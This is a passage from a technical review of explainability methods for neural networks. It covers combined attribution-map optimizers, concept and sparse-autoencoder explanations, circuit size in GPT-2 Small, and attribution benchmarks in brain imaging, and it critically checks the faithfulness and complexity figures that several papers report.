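2. The optimizer computes a weighted average of the eight maps, giving more weight to methods with higher faithfulness and lower complexity. The researchers set these weights using ten randomly chosen validation inputs.
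3. A second network, the reconstruction network, takes the eight maps and their average and produces a new map.
4. A final layer doubles the resolution of the new map in every direction.

Three of the eight maps are versions of SHAP, two depend on Guided Backpropagation, and several use the same gradients. The maps are therefore not independent, and combining them will not cancel errors that the methods share.

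Mamalakis and colleagues trained the reconstruction network to minimise a loss with three terms:

$$\text{loss} = -0.5\,F + 0.3\,H + 0.2\,L_{\text{sim}}$$

Here $F$ is the faithfulness correlation and $H$ is the entropy. The term $L_{\text{sim}}$ is low when the new map resembles the weighted average in brightness, contrast and pattern. It averages two comparisons, one at the original resolution and one at the doubled resolution. The researchers chose the three weights by trying different combinations.

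The similarity term is meant to speed up training and keep the network from producing trivial maps, such as random noise or a single bright spot. Faithfulness has the largest weight, but the terms have very different ranges. The correlation cannot exceed 1, while the entropy of a map with 64 × 64 × 64 voxels can reach 12.48. If the scores enter the formula unscaled, raising faithfulness from 0.08 to 0.20 improves the loss by 0.06, the same amount as lowering the entropy by 0.2.

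A map with one bright voxel would then have a much lower loss than anything the optimizer produced. Its entropy is zero, which lowers the loss by about 3.6 compared with a typical result, while even the worst possible faithfulness and similarity would add only 0.9. The similarity term in this formula is therefore far too weak to rule out such a map. The researchers may have rescaled the scores before combining them, or training may have stopped long before it reached the minimum. Either way, we can't infer the balance between faithfulness and simplicity from the numbers 0.5 and 0.3.

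Subhash and colleagues describe a proposal to evaluate explanations along the whole curve from maximum faithfulness to minimum complexity, which avoids relying on one set of weights. Training the optimizer with several weights for complexity would trace such a curve and show whether the optimizer beats the eight original methods at every level of simplicity or only at one.

The doubled resolution raises a different problem. The classifier's input had 64 voxels in each direction and the final map has 128, so the map contains detail the classifier never received. The loss measures only how similar this finer map is to an enlarged copy of the weighted average, not how faithful it is. Mamalakis and colleagues argue that more detail is valuable in neuroscience and that the finer maps agree better with the protocol for identifying the fold. This agreement is evidence that the maps are plausible,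 but detail smaller than an input voxel cannot show what the classifier used.

### Checking the reported gains

Mamalakis and colleagues report that the optimizer's faithfulness was on average 155% higher than that of the best single method on the brain scans and 63% higher on CIFAR-10. They also report lower complexity than any single method on both tasks. The figures in the preprint allow some simple checks:

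| | Brain scans | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's faithfulness | just over 0.20 | just over 0.17 |
| Reported gain over the best single method | 155% | 63% |
| Best single method's score, calculated from the gain | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Best single method's score, as stated | not stated | 0.07 |
| Optimizer's entropy | just under 12.15 | just under 9.34 |
| Highest possible entropy at the input's resolution | 12.48 | 6.93 |

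The 63% gain in faithfulness reported for CIFAR-10 doesn't match the scores, because an increase from 0.07 to 0.17 is about 143%. Rounding can't explain the difference, but averaging the percentage gains over classes or images might. By either figure, the optimizer scored higher than the methods it combined.

All the scores are low, however. A correlation of 0.20 means the map's scores account for about 4% of the variation in the output drops, compared with about 0.6% for a correlation of 0.08. The 155% gain sounds large mainly because the starting correlation was close to zero.

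A perfect correlation of 1 is possible on this measure. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proves that several ordinary methods, including occlusion and Integrated Gradients, reach it when they explain only a network's last layer. The output is a linear function of that layer's inputs, so a separate score for each input can describe it exactly. Explaining a whole network in terms of voxels is much harder, and 0.20 may be a good result for that task, but it doesn't justify calling the map an accurate account of the network's decision.

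The complexity score for the brain scans is more surprising because it is close to the maximum. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 12.15 is equivalent to spreading the map's weight evenly over about 189,000 of the 262,144 voxels, or 72% of the volume. The map may have been simpler than the other eight, but it still covers too many voxels for anyone to take in.

Many of the published pictures look much clearer because they show only the top 10% of the scores. Cutting off the other 90% changes a map's complexity and faithfulness, so these pictures do not show the maps that the researchers evaluated.

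The CIFAR-10 complexity score of 9.34 is too high for a map of 32 by 32 pixels if entropy is measured with natural logarithms. The maximum would be 6.93, or 8.03 if the three colour values of each pixel count separately. The score must come from a larger grid or a different logarithm. If the researchers used base 2, the brain score would mean only about 4,500 effective voxels.

The brain-scan entropies seem more likely to use natural logarithms. The earlier framework, which the researchers scored with the same software, had entropies close to 14.6. In natural logarithms, this corresponds to about 2.2 million voxels, a reasonable number for a detailed brain image. In base 2, it would be about 25,000, fewer than in a cube 30 voxels wide. The base hardly matters for the CIFAR-10 comparison. The simplest single method had an entropy of 9.38, so the optimizer reduced the effective number of pixels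 by only about 4%.

### What happened to the negative scores

Before combining the maps, Mamalakis and colleagues replaced every negative score with zero. In a two-class task, evidence against "fold present" is evidence for "fold absent", so this step can remove half of the explanation. The researchers plan to include negative scores in future work.

A small example shows how this can make a map look better. Suppose a network computes $3a + 2b - 2c$ and ignores a fourth input, $d$. With every input at 1 and a baseline of 0, the exact map is $(3, 2, -2, 0)$. Replacing the negative score with zero gives $(3, 2, 0, 0)$. This lowers the entropy from 1.08 to 0.67 and the faithfulness correlation only from 1 to 0.93. But the new map no longer distinguishes $c$, which lowers the output by 2, from $d$, which has no effect.

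Removing negative scores also affects the comparison with the eight original methods. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP use negative scores to make their totals match the change in the network's output. Without those scores, the totals no longer match, and the maps may be less faithful than the ones these methods normally produce. The reported gains are therefore over altered versions of these methods.

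It also helps explain why simpler ways of combining the maps failed. The researchers tried the weighted average alone and a version in which a network learned the weights. Both had about the same faithfulness and complexity as the existing methods. When no score is negative, a weighted average can't be simpler than the simplest map in it, so neither version could have succeeded on complexity.

### Training on the score used for judging

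Only the reconstruction network clearly improved the scores. Mamalakis and colleagues take this as evidence that combining explanations requires a non-linear method. That may be true, because a network could learn, for example, to give more weight to DeepLIFT in some regions and to SHAP in others. But a network that can produce almost any map can also exploit faults in the scores more easily, and the researchers trained this one on the same two scores they used to evaluate it.

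The network was tested on inputs held out of training. This guards against one kind of overfitting, because a network that had only memorised its training maps would do badly on new inputs. But it does not guard against faults in the score itself, which are the same for training and test inputs. If replacing voxels with a certain baseline gives bright areas an advantage, the network can learn to highlight bright areas, and those areas will also score well on new scans.

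Fake-CAM showed how large such faults can be by achieving a nearly perfect average drop with the same explanation for every image. Its designers did this deliberately, but an optimizer can find a similar weakness without anyone intending it or noticing. The risk is greater when a method is trained on the score than when the score is only a test that its designers didn't optimize for.

The similarity term reduces this risk by keeping the new map close to maps from the classifier, but it also pulls the new map towards the errors those maps share. If the term is strong, the result can't be much better than the average, and if it is weak, little prevents the network from exploiting the score. We can't judge whether the balance is right by looking at the maps. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that the optimizer's maps cover all parts of the aeroplane and highlight brain regions where the fold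 is usually found. Both observations concern plausibility, and a classifier may use something else. For example, the deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined relied on padding at the edge of the picture to recognise aeroplanes.

They also cite agreement with the earlier 3D framework as support. This is weak evidence because the framework used the same people's scans and based most of its weighting on anatomy. It also found no specific focus on the region containing the fold.

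Researchers could test the optimizer better by scoring its maps with measures it was not trained on, such as deletion with several different baselines. They could also randomise the classifier's weights, recompute the eight maps and pass them through the trained optimizer. If the fold region were still highlighted, the reconstruction network would be reproducing a pattern from its training, regardless of what the classifier was doing. A third test would use a classifier built so that part of the scan cannot affect its output, and check that the optimizer leaves that part blank.

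A more accurate classifier would also help, since explaining a network that is wrong about a quarter of the scans may reveal little about the fold. *A self-supervised learning framework for discovering cortical folding patterns under genetic influence* describes a newer network that learns from unlabelled images of the anterior cingulate region alone. Earlier tests on outside datasets labelled by experts showed that this type of network can encode whether a fold is present. Because the newer network receives only one region, an explanation of its output could not wrongly attribute that output to a distant part of the brain.

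### Other explainers trained for faithfulness

*DeepFaith* (2025) also trains one network on maps from several explanation methods, but first removes near-duplicates and low-quality maps. The network learns to reproduce the patterns in the remaining maps, and a second part of the loss rewards agreement between the scores and local changes in the explained model's output. On 12 tasks, with six models and six datasets, the trained network had the best overall faithfulness across ten measures.

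Using ten measures makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a fault in one of them. But the researchers derived their training target from a formula that covers several common faithfulness measures, so the tests were not independent of the training. They also argue that one explanation can be optimal for all the measures in the formula. No explanation can be optimal for every faithfulness measure, though, because Picard and colleagues showed that even for a linear model, the best ranking of features depends on whether the test sets them to zero or adds noise to them. Researchers therefore have to decide what an explanation should describe before they train a network to produce it.

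Møller and colleagues train directly on the insertion and deletion curves instead of using the other methods' maps. These curves depend on the order of the scores. A small change to a score usually leaves the order unchanged and occasionally switches two pixels, so the curves provide no useful signal for ordinary training. Møller and colleagues derived a smooth objective that can replace them during training, and calculated how many random samples are needed to estimate the area under the curves. They added this objective to NEM, an existing explainer.

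The resulting method is fast enough to explain video as it plays, whereas the optimizer for brain scans must first run eight other methods. The faster method also did well on measures of robustness, which is better evidence than a high insertion score alone. Møller and colleagues suggest that other explanation methods could use the same objective. If many do, insertion and deletion will become less useful for comparing them, and researchers will need other tests of faithfulness.

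## Explaining with concepts, learned features and circuits

Even after Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on both scores, their maps still seemed to spread over most of the brain volume. Another approach is to explain with units larger than pixels or voxels. An explanation could then list two items, "bed" and "pillow", where the same evidence in pixels might fill thousands of entries. Readers can also use larger units to identify *what* the network responded to, which they could not do with the heatmaps in the fox experiment. But somebody has to translate the network's numbers into these units, and the translation can be wrong.

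### Concepts chosen in advance

*UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a method with separate settings for faithfulness and understandability. The method needs photographs that people have labelled with concepts such as "bed" or "sky". One linear function estimates the concepts from a layer inside the network, and another predicts the network's output from those concepts. The result is a weighted list of 16 or 32 concepts.

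The understandability setting controls whether a concept enters the list as yes or no, as a probability, or as an unrestricted number. "Bed: yes" is easier to reason with than "bed: 3.7". The faithfulness setting controls whether the explanation has to imitate all the network's class scores or only its top answer.

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained three versions of a network that classifies scenes. For explanations that had to imitate all the scores, they measured the average distance between the explanation's output and the network's:

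| Form of the concepts | Indoor or outdoor | 16 groups of scenes | Individual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 4.20 | 2.95 | 4.12 |
| Unrestricted numbers | 0.93 | 1.26 | 2.20 |

The more understandable form imitated the network less well in all three cases, but the pattern has exceptions. For the indoor-outdoor network, probabilities did worse than yes or no, with a distance of 6.79. When the explanation only had to match the top answer, unrestricted numbers gave the worst distance for that network, 15.08. The second exception may matter less, because the distance compares scores that these explanations did not have to imitate.

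Two features of the method help explain the gap in the table. The yes-or-no version uses people's labels rather than the network's own estimates, so if the network mistakes a sofa for a bed, the explanation still receives "bed: no". An unrestricted number can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that this may even include concepts nobody labelled. A reader who takes "bed" literally then understands less of the network than the distance suggests.

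The chosen concepts also changed with the settings. For "bedroom", the yes-or-no explanation fitted to all the scores relied most on "bed", "building" (as evidence against) and "pillow". The one fitted only to the top answer relied on "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan". Two settings typically shared only one or two of the ten most important concepts for a class. Some of this disagreement arose because the researchers removed overlapping concepts separately for each level of understandability. But that can't explain the difference for "bedroom", because both explanations used yes-or-no concepts from the same list.

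Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, control the balance with a single weight, $\alpha$. They train a decoder to turn a layer's activity back into a picture $\hat X$ of the input $X$, minimising

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_i (X_i - \hat X_i)^2 + \alpha \cdot \text{classification loss of } \hat X$$

With a small $\alpha$, the picture resembles the original and looks familiar. A larger $\alpha$ favours whatever is needed for the classification, even if the picture looks strange. The decoder also adds blur, which a viewer might blame on the classifier. Schneider and Vlachos therefore show a second reconstruction from an ordinary autoencoder with the same architecture, and attribute only the differences between the two pictures to the classifier.

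### Finding concepts that preserve the prediction

A list drawn up in advance can't include a concept that nobody thought of, such as the corner tag on the horse photographs. FACE, by Bhusal and colleagues, finds its own concepts. It records the activity of a late layer for many pictures of one class in a table $A$, then approximates $A$ by the product $UW^\top$ of two smaller tables with no negative numbers. $W$ contains 25 concepts, each a recurring pattern of activity, and $U$ records how strongly each one is present. The concepts have no names, so people have to work out what each one means from the image patches where it is strongest.

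Two earlier methods, ICE and CRAFT, only try to make $UW^\top$ close to $A$. This is not enough, because the final layer can turn a small error in the activity into a large change in the answer. Bhusal and colleagues took pictures that the network had classified correctly and replaced the real activity with CRAFT's reconstruction. For pictures of trains, accuracy fell from 100% to 40%. FACE adds a penalty for changing the prediction:

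$$\min_{U,W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|A - UW^\top\|_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\|\,h(UW^\top)\big)$$

Here $h$ gives the class probabilities, and the KL divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The results for one network on ImageNet were:

| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | Concept insertion (higher is better) | Concept deletion (higher is better) | Gini index |
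|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.537 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.895 |

Concept deletion uses the area *above* the accuracy curve, so a higher score is better. FACE had the best insertion, deletion and Gini scores for both networks and all three image collections. It never had the lowest reconstruction error, because it gives up some accuracy in describing the layer's activity to preserve the network's answer.

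These faithfulness tests are fairly easy to pass, because they remove and restore concepts just before the network's final layer, where even some ordinary attribution methods get a perfect faithfulness correlation. The scores don't show how the network computed the concepts from pixels.

For the class "grey hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair, while FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. Changing the hair colour without changing the face would test this directly. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether FACE's concepts help people, and they acknowledge that they don't know how the added penalty affects human understanding.

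### Sparse autoencoders

FACE explains one class at a time, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to list all the features that a layer represents. Researchers developed SAEs for language models and now use them on image networks too. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks represent more features than they have units by storing each feature as a pattern across many units, called a direction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the basic method:

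1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activity $x$ of one layer.
2. Compute $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$. This list has many more entries than $x$, but most of them are zero. Each entry is a feature, and a positive value means that the feature is active.
3. Rebuild the activity as $\hat x = W_D h + b_D$, which adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths.
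4. Train the weights to minimise $\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features.

A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs to represent 2,304 numbers from a language model as 32, 64 or 128 active features from a dictionary of 65,536.

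Using fewer active features usually makes the reconstruction worse. Suppose the activity is the sum of four perpendicular features with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, so its squared length is 30. Keeping the three strongest leaves a squared error of 1, or 3% of the squared length. Keeping two leaves 17%, and keeping one leaves 47%.

*SAEBench* also measures how well the language model still works when the reconstruction replaces the real activity. The measure is called loss recovered:

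$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H$ is the model's error in predicting the next word: $H_{\text{orig}}$ with the real activity, $H^*$ with the reconstruction and $H_0$ with the activity set to zero. If these errors are 2, 2.5 and 12, the score is 0.95. But if the errors use natural logarithms, the rise from 2 to 2.5 means that the model typically gives the correct next word only about 61% of its former probability. The score is still high because setting the whole layer to zero raises the error far more, so the choice of baseline matters here as well.

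### Are sparser features easier to interpret?

Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs with between 20 and 1,000 active features. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe a feature, then measuring how accurately it could use the description to predict which new texts would activate that feature. Sparser SAEs often did better on this test but reconstructed the network's activity less well. No level of sparsity was best for every purpose, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active features as a compromise.

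Sparsity can also make features misleading. A text about a pig might need two active features, "pig" and "mammal". In feature absorption, an SAE can activate only one by including the mammal information in the "pig" feature and making the "mammal" feature respond to every mammal except pigs. The reconstruction is just as good, but the label "mammal" is now wrong for pigs. Similarly, a feature for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason. Sparser SAEs had more absorption, so they could score better on descriptions while separating concepts less cleanly.

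Some of the conflict between interpretability and reconstruction comes from how people train SAEs. Balagansky and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs with 128 active features tended to be less interpretable than those with 32. They then trained one SAE to reconstruct a language model's activity well from its strongest feature alone, from its two strongest, and so on up to 128. This SAE's interpretability score with 128 active features was almost the same as with 32, and its reconstructions were at least as good as those of the ordinary SAEs. The study used one language model and an automated score, and Balagansky and colleagues say that the result needs checking with people.

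Differences in these scores can also be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE five times and got an average interpretability score of 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. By this estimate, the scores of two SAEs tested once each should differ by at least 0.016 before anyone treats the difference as real. Chanin then trained four similar designs three times each. Only seven of 34 measures, not including the interpretability score, showed differences between the designs that could be confidently distinguished from random variation. Chanin recommends against using two other *SAEBench* measures, which sometimes got worse as SAEs trained.

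For image networks, there is even less reason to treat sparsity as a measure of interpretability. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted the description test by having a model caption each patch of an image. A language model then described a feature from the captions and predicted its strength in other patches. The resulting score, which the researchers checked in a study with people, did not correlate with the standard measures, including sparsity and reconstruction. Those measures also did not correlate with one another.

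Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with concepts that people had marked in images. A concept could match a group of features, since an SAE might split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. They also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a striped versus a plain belly, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. SAEs with more features matched the annotations better but tended to respond less accurately to the changes, so medium-sized ones worked best overall.

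The pairs of images test whether a feature responds to the attribute itself or to something that usually appears with it. This is an advantage over heatmaps, since a heatmap covering a bird's belly can't show whether the network responded to the stripes or to the belly. Klotz and colleagues also tested untrained SAEs, and only their own two measures reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason for such comparisons. SAEs with some parts frozen at random values came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when researchers used five features at a time to detect known concepts. A good score on that test is therefore weak evidence that training found the network's own features.

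### How labels can mislead

A feature's values are calculated directly from the network's activity, but its label is someone's guess about what those values mean. An explanation can therefore use the right features and still mislead because of their labels. Heatmaps don't have this problem, although people may misread them in other ways.

The usual test of a feature's label is whether it predicts when the feature is active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this test can't distinguish a label that describes what the feature does from one that describes something correlated with it. If huskies and snow always appear together in the test photographs, "husky" and "snow" predict equally well. A reader given the label "husky" would conclude that the network recognises the dog, when it may only be detecting the snow.

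Labels can also be too vague. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features from two language models, each with a short label written by an expert. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" described 101 features. On average, someone who knew a feature's label would be as uncertain about which feature it was as if they were choosing among about seven equally likely ones. A short list of labels may therefore look simple because it leaves out differences in what the features do.

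Automatic labels can introduce further errors into research that treats them as correct answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports on a model trained to describe features, with a second language model judging the descriptions. In the cases the judge scored lowest, the researchers attributed 43.5% of the errors to poor labels in the original data and 11% to the judge. Another 18% involved features that were active too rarely to describe well, and about 27% were clear mistakes by the trained model.

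Natural language autoencoders need no separate labelling step. One part writes an English description of the network's internal state, and another rebuilds the state from that description alone. This tests whether the description contains enough information to identify the state, but not whether it explains how the network uses the state.

### Circuits and the size of a faithful explanation

Features describe what a layer represents, but not how the network uses them to produce an answer. A circuit is a subset of the network's connections that reproduces a particular behaviour. The number of connections is a measure of complexity, so researchers can ask how many a circuit needs to reach a given level of faithfulness.

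*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compares two versions of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Both started from the same trained model and continued training on the same billion tokens (words or parts of words). One had ordinary training, and the other also trained on inputs altered to mislead it. Both got more than 99% right when completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, then Tom gave the bill to", where the answer is "Anna".

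To find a circuit, Elimadi ran each sentence normally and with the two names swapped. A method based on Integrated Gradients estimated how much each of the 32,491 connections affected the answer. Elimadi then kept the $k$ most important connections at their normal values, gave the others their values from the swapped sentence, and measured

$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}) - Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{normal}) - Y(\text{swapped})}$$

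$Y$ is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. $F$ is 1 if the circuit fully restores the model's normal $Y$ and 0 if $Y$ is no higher than for the swapped sentence. Using values from another real sentence avoids the strange inputs that deletion tests create by blacking out pixels. But connections with the same values in both sentences then can't affect the result, even if the model needs them to predict that a name comes next.

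The table shows the smallest number of connections tested that reached each level of faithfulness:

| Model | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the ordinary model needed fewer connections than the adversarially trained one, but at 90% and 95% it needed many more. Which model has the simpler explanation therefore depends on how faithful the explanation must be. Elimadi does not count anything below 85% as a circuit, because such explanations reproduce the behaviour too poorly. The order at 70% also did not hold in a second pair of models trained on different text, where the adversarially trained model needed fewer connections at that level too.

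The adversarially trained model also looked simpler when analyzed with an SAE. With the same number of active features, the SAE reconstructed its activity with slightly less error, and 1,196 features were active on the task, compared with 1,612 for the ordinary model. The two models' circuits were nevertheless the same size at 80% and 85% faithfulness, so these figures alone do not predict which model has the smaller circuit at every level of faithfulness.

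The advantage at high faithfulness appeared in all six adversarially trained versions and in the second pair, but its exact size is uncertain. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, roughly doubling each time, so the true number behind the reported 16,000 connections lies somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000. The ordinary model reached 89% with 2,000 connections, just short of 90%. The other model reached 97% with 2,000 but fell to 92% with 4,000. If we require faithfulness to stay above 95% at every larger size tested, the other model needs 8,000 connections, and the gap shrinks from eightfold to twofold.

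All the models come from GPT-2 Small, and the main comparison covers one task. On a second task, the adversarially trained model also had a smaller circuit at 95%, but it did worse on the task, so Elimadi does not treat that result as a fair comparison. Even the adversarially trained model's circuit of 2,000 connections, about 6% of the network's total, is far too large for a person to follow one connection at a time. Somebody would have to group the connections and describe what each group does, and those descriptions could be wrong in the same ways as feature labels.

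## Brain imaging: faithful maps against known anatomy and function

Attribution maps are still the usual kind of explanation in brain imaging. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey covering 409 papers, lists Grad-CAM, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), occlusion and Guided Backpropagation as the most common methods, and warns that their popularity is not evidence of reliability. Some researchers use the maps to find out how a network reaches its answers, while others use the network only as an instrument for learning about the brain. A map can serve the first purpose well and the second badly, because a network doesn't have to use everything in the brain that is related to its task.

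### Why maps of the brain are hard to check

Most people can see whether a map for "cat" covers the cat, but Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* that even specialists have little intuition about what a map of a brain scan should look like. This makes it easy to notice the highlighted regions that fit one's expectations and ignore the rest. The features that matter in brain scans are also often subtle and spread out, unlike the sharp-edged objects in photographs (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*).

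Measures of activity and anatomy are also strongly correlated between different parts of the brain, so a network can often get the same information from several places. Knowing the task therefore doesn't tell us which voxels the network used. Small samples make this worse, because a scan can have hundreds of thousands of voxels while a study may include only a few dozen people, and many different combinations of voxels may fit the data equally well.

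### Recognising mental states from brain activity

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, measured both faithfulness and plausibility on functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. They trained networks to tell what a person was doing or experiencing during one trial of an experiment, using three datasets:

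| Dataset | People | Mental states | Average test accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and rejection | 58 | Painful heat, thinking about an ex-partner | 89.3% | 50% |
| Movement | 44 | Moving the left or right hand, the left or right foot, or the tongue | 96.2% | 20% |
| Working memory | 44 | Seeing bodies, faces, places or tools | 77.8% | 25% |

Each input was a map of the brain's estimated response in one trial. Thomas and colleagues held out 20% of the people for testing, which was only about nine people in each of the smaller datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset from different random starting points and applied nine attribution methods to each network.

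To measure faithfulness, they set the highest-scoring voxels to zero, increasing the share from 0% to 50%, and recorded the share at which the network's accuracy first fell to chance. A smaller share indicated a more faithful method.

To measure plausibility, they compared the maps with two other analyses. The first was a general linear model (GLM), the standard statistical analysis, which tests each voxel separately for a difference in activity between one mental state and the others. The second was a meta-analysis by NeuroQuery, which uses the text of 13,459 published brain imaging studies to predict where activity should appear. They measured agreement by mutual information, which is high when knowing a voxel's value on one map helps to predict its value on the other. Unlike correlation, it can detect a relation in which a network uses both unusually active and unusually quiet voxels as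 evidence for a state. Correlation with the GLM still gave the same pattern of results.

They also repeated the two checks that randomise a network's weights and its training labels. The table shows which methods did comparatively well:

| Method | Agrees with other evidence | Faithful | Passes both randomisation checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient multiplied by input | No | Yes | No |
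| DeepLIFT SHAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Yes | No | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | No | No |

DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over many reference inputs, in this case 50 drawn from the data. No method was both faithful and in good agreement with the other evidence. Guided Backpropagation passed the randomisation checks here, although it had failed them on photographs.

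In the maps for seeing faces, most methods highlighted the fusiform face area, a region known to respond to faces. The GLM also found activity in parts of the temporal and parietal lobes. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation marked these areas too, while the more faithful methods mostly left them out.

This is a conflict between faithfulness and *plausibility*. Thomas and colleagues did not measure entropy or any other form of complexity, so their results don't show that the more faithful maps were harder to read. In the faces example, the more faithful maps covered less of the brain.

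### Redundant voxels

Thomas and colleagues explain the conflict by redundancy. Suppose voxels $a$ and $b$ both have the value 1 when a person sees a face and 0 otherwise. A network that computes $f = a$ is always right. Testing each voxel separately with the GLM shows that both are related to faces, but a perfectly faithful map gives $b$ a score of zero because $f$ does not depend on $b$. Both results are correct, since the GLM measures how voxels respond to faces, while the map shows which voxels the network uses.

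A classifier may be able to recognise Alzheimer's disease from part of the temporal lobe alone, but a map showing this would not mean that the disease spares the rest of the brain (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*).

Redundancy alone doesn't explain why the gradient methods agreed better with the GLM, because if the network uses only voxel $a$ ($f = a$), the gradient for voxel $b$ is also zero. Thomas and colleagues add that gradients show every voxel the network is sensitive to, even those that contributed little to the present decision. If $f = a + b$ and $b$ is inactive in one trial, the gradient marks both voxels, while the gradient multiplied by the input marks only $a$. Both parts of the explanation, redundancy and sensitivity, are reasonable, but the study did not test them directly. Researchers could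 test for redundancy by removing the highlighted voxels and training a new network. If it still recognised the mental states, the remaining voxels must have contained much of the same information.

The faithfulness test may also have favoured methods that take account of each feature's present value, because it uses a baseline of zero. Suppose the score for "faces" is $p - 2q$, with $p = 3$ and $q = 1$. The gradient has a larger magnitude for $q$, so a plain gradient map ranks $q$ first. But setting $q$ to zero raises the score from 1 to 3, while setting $p$ to zero lowers it to −2. The gradient multiplied by the input gives $p$ a score of 3 and $q$ a score of −2, so it correctly ranks $p$ first for this test. Picard and colleagues proved for linear models that a zero baseline favours methods that use present values, and all five methods that Thomas and colleagues found faithful use them.

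Zero is a better baseline in these response maps than black is in a photograph, because it means roughly "no response". The result is therefore good evidence about which voxels contributed to the decisions. It is weaker evidence that gradient maps are unfaithful in general, since they measure the effect of small changes rather than contributions.

### One recommendation for each purpose

Thomas and colleagues recommend choosing the method by purpose. To understand the network's decisions, they suggest DeepLIFT SHAP, or ordinary DeepLIFT if computing time is short. They suggest Integrated Gradients when the available software cannot apply DeepLIFT to the network. To study how mental states relate to brain activity, they suggest Guided Backpropagation for convolutional networks with ReLU units and the plain gradient for networks without them.

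The second recommendation is harder to justify. If researchers choose a method because its maps resemble the GLM's, the maps add little where they agree with the GLM's, and researchers can't tell whether any differences reflect something new about the brain or a fault in the method. A network could find combinations of voxels that a GLM, which tests one voxel at a time, would miss, but choosing methods this way would tend to hide those findings.

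Thomas and colleagues also advise comparing every map with standard analyses and considering whether a deep network is needed. For studies of a few mental states in tens to a hundred people, they think simpler models, which are easier to explain, would often be good enough.

### Alzheimer's disease

Structural MRI shows anatomy instead of activity. In an early study that used it, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a network to distinguish scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. The network classified 88% of the test scans correctly. They then used a brain atlas, which divides the brain into named regions, to turn each LRP map into scores for those regions.

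Brain regions can be ranked in several ways, which give different results. Adding up the scores in each region favours large regions. Dividing the sum by the region's volume removes this advantage. Böhle and colleagues also calculated a "gain", which is a region's total divided by the average total in healthy people. Ranking by gain put regions of the temporal lobe near the top, including the hippocampus, which Alzheimer's disease is known to damage. But this ranking changed much more than the other two when the researchers adjusted an LRP setting that controls the weight given to negative evidence.

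Among correctly classified patients, the LRP score of the hippocampus correlated with its volume at −0.56, so patients with a smaller hippocampus tended to have higher scores. For Guided Backpropagation, the correlation was 0.10 and not statistically significant. The LRP maps also showed much more relevance in patients than in healthy people, while the Guided Backpropagation maps looked similar in both groups.

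Böhle and colleagues count both results in favour of LRP. But LRP divides up the network's score for "Alzheimer's disease", which is normally lower for a healthy person, so there is less relevance to distribute. The correlation with volume is more informative, but it supports the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. A network could detect some other change that usually accompanies a shrunken hippocampus, and an unfaithful method could still highlight the hippocampus. The researchers acknowledge that they had no ground truth to compare the maps with.

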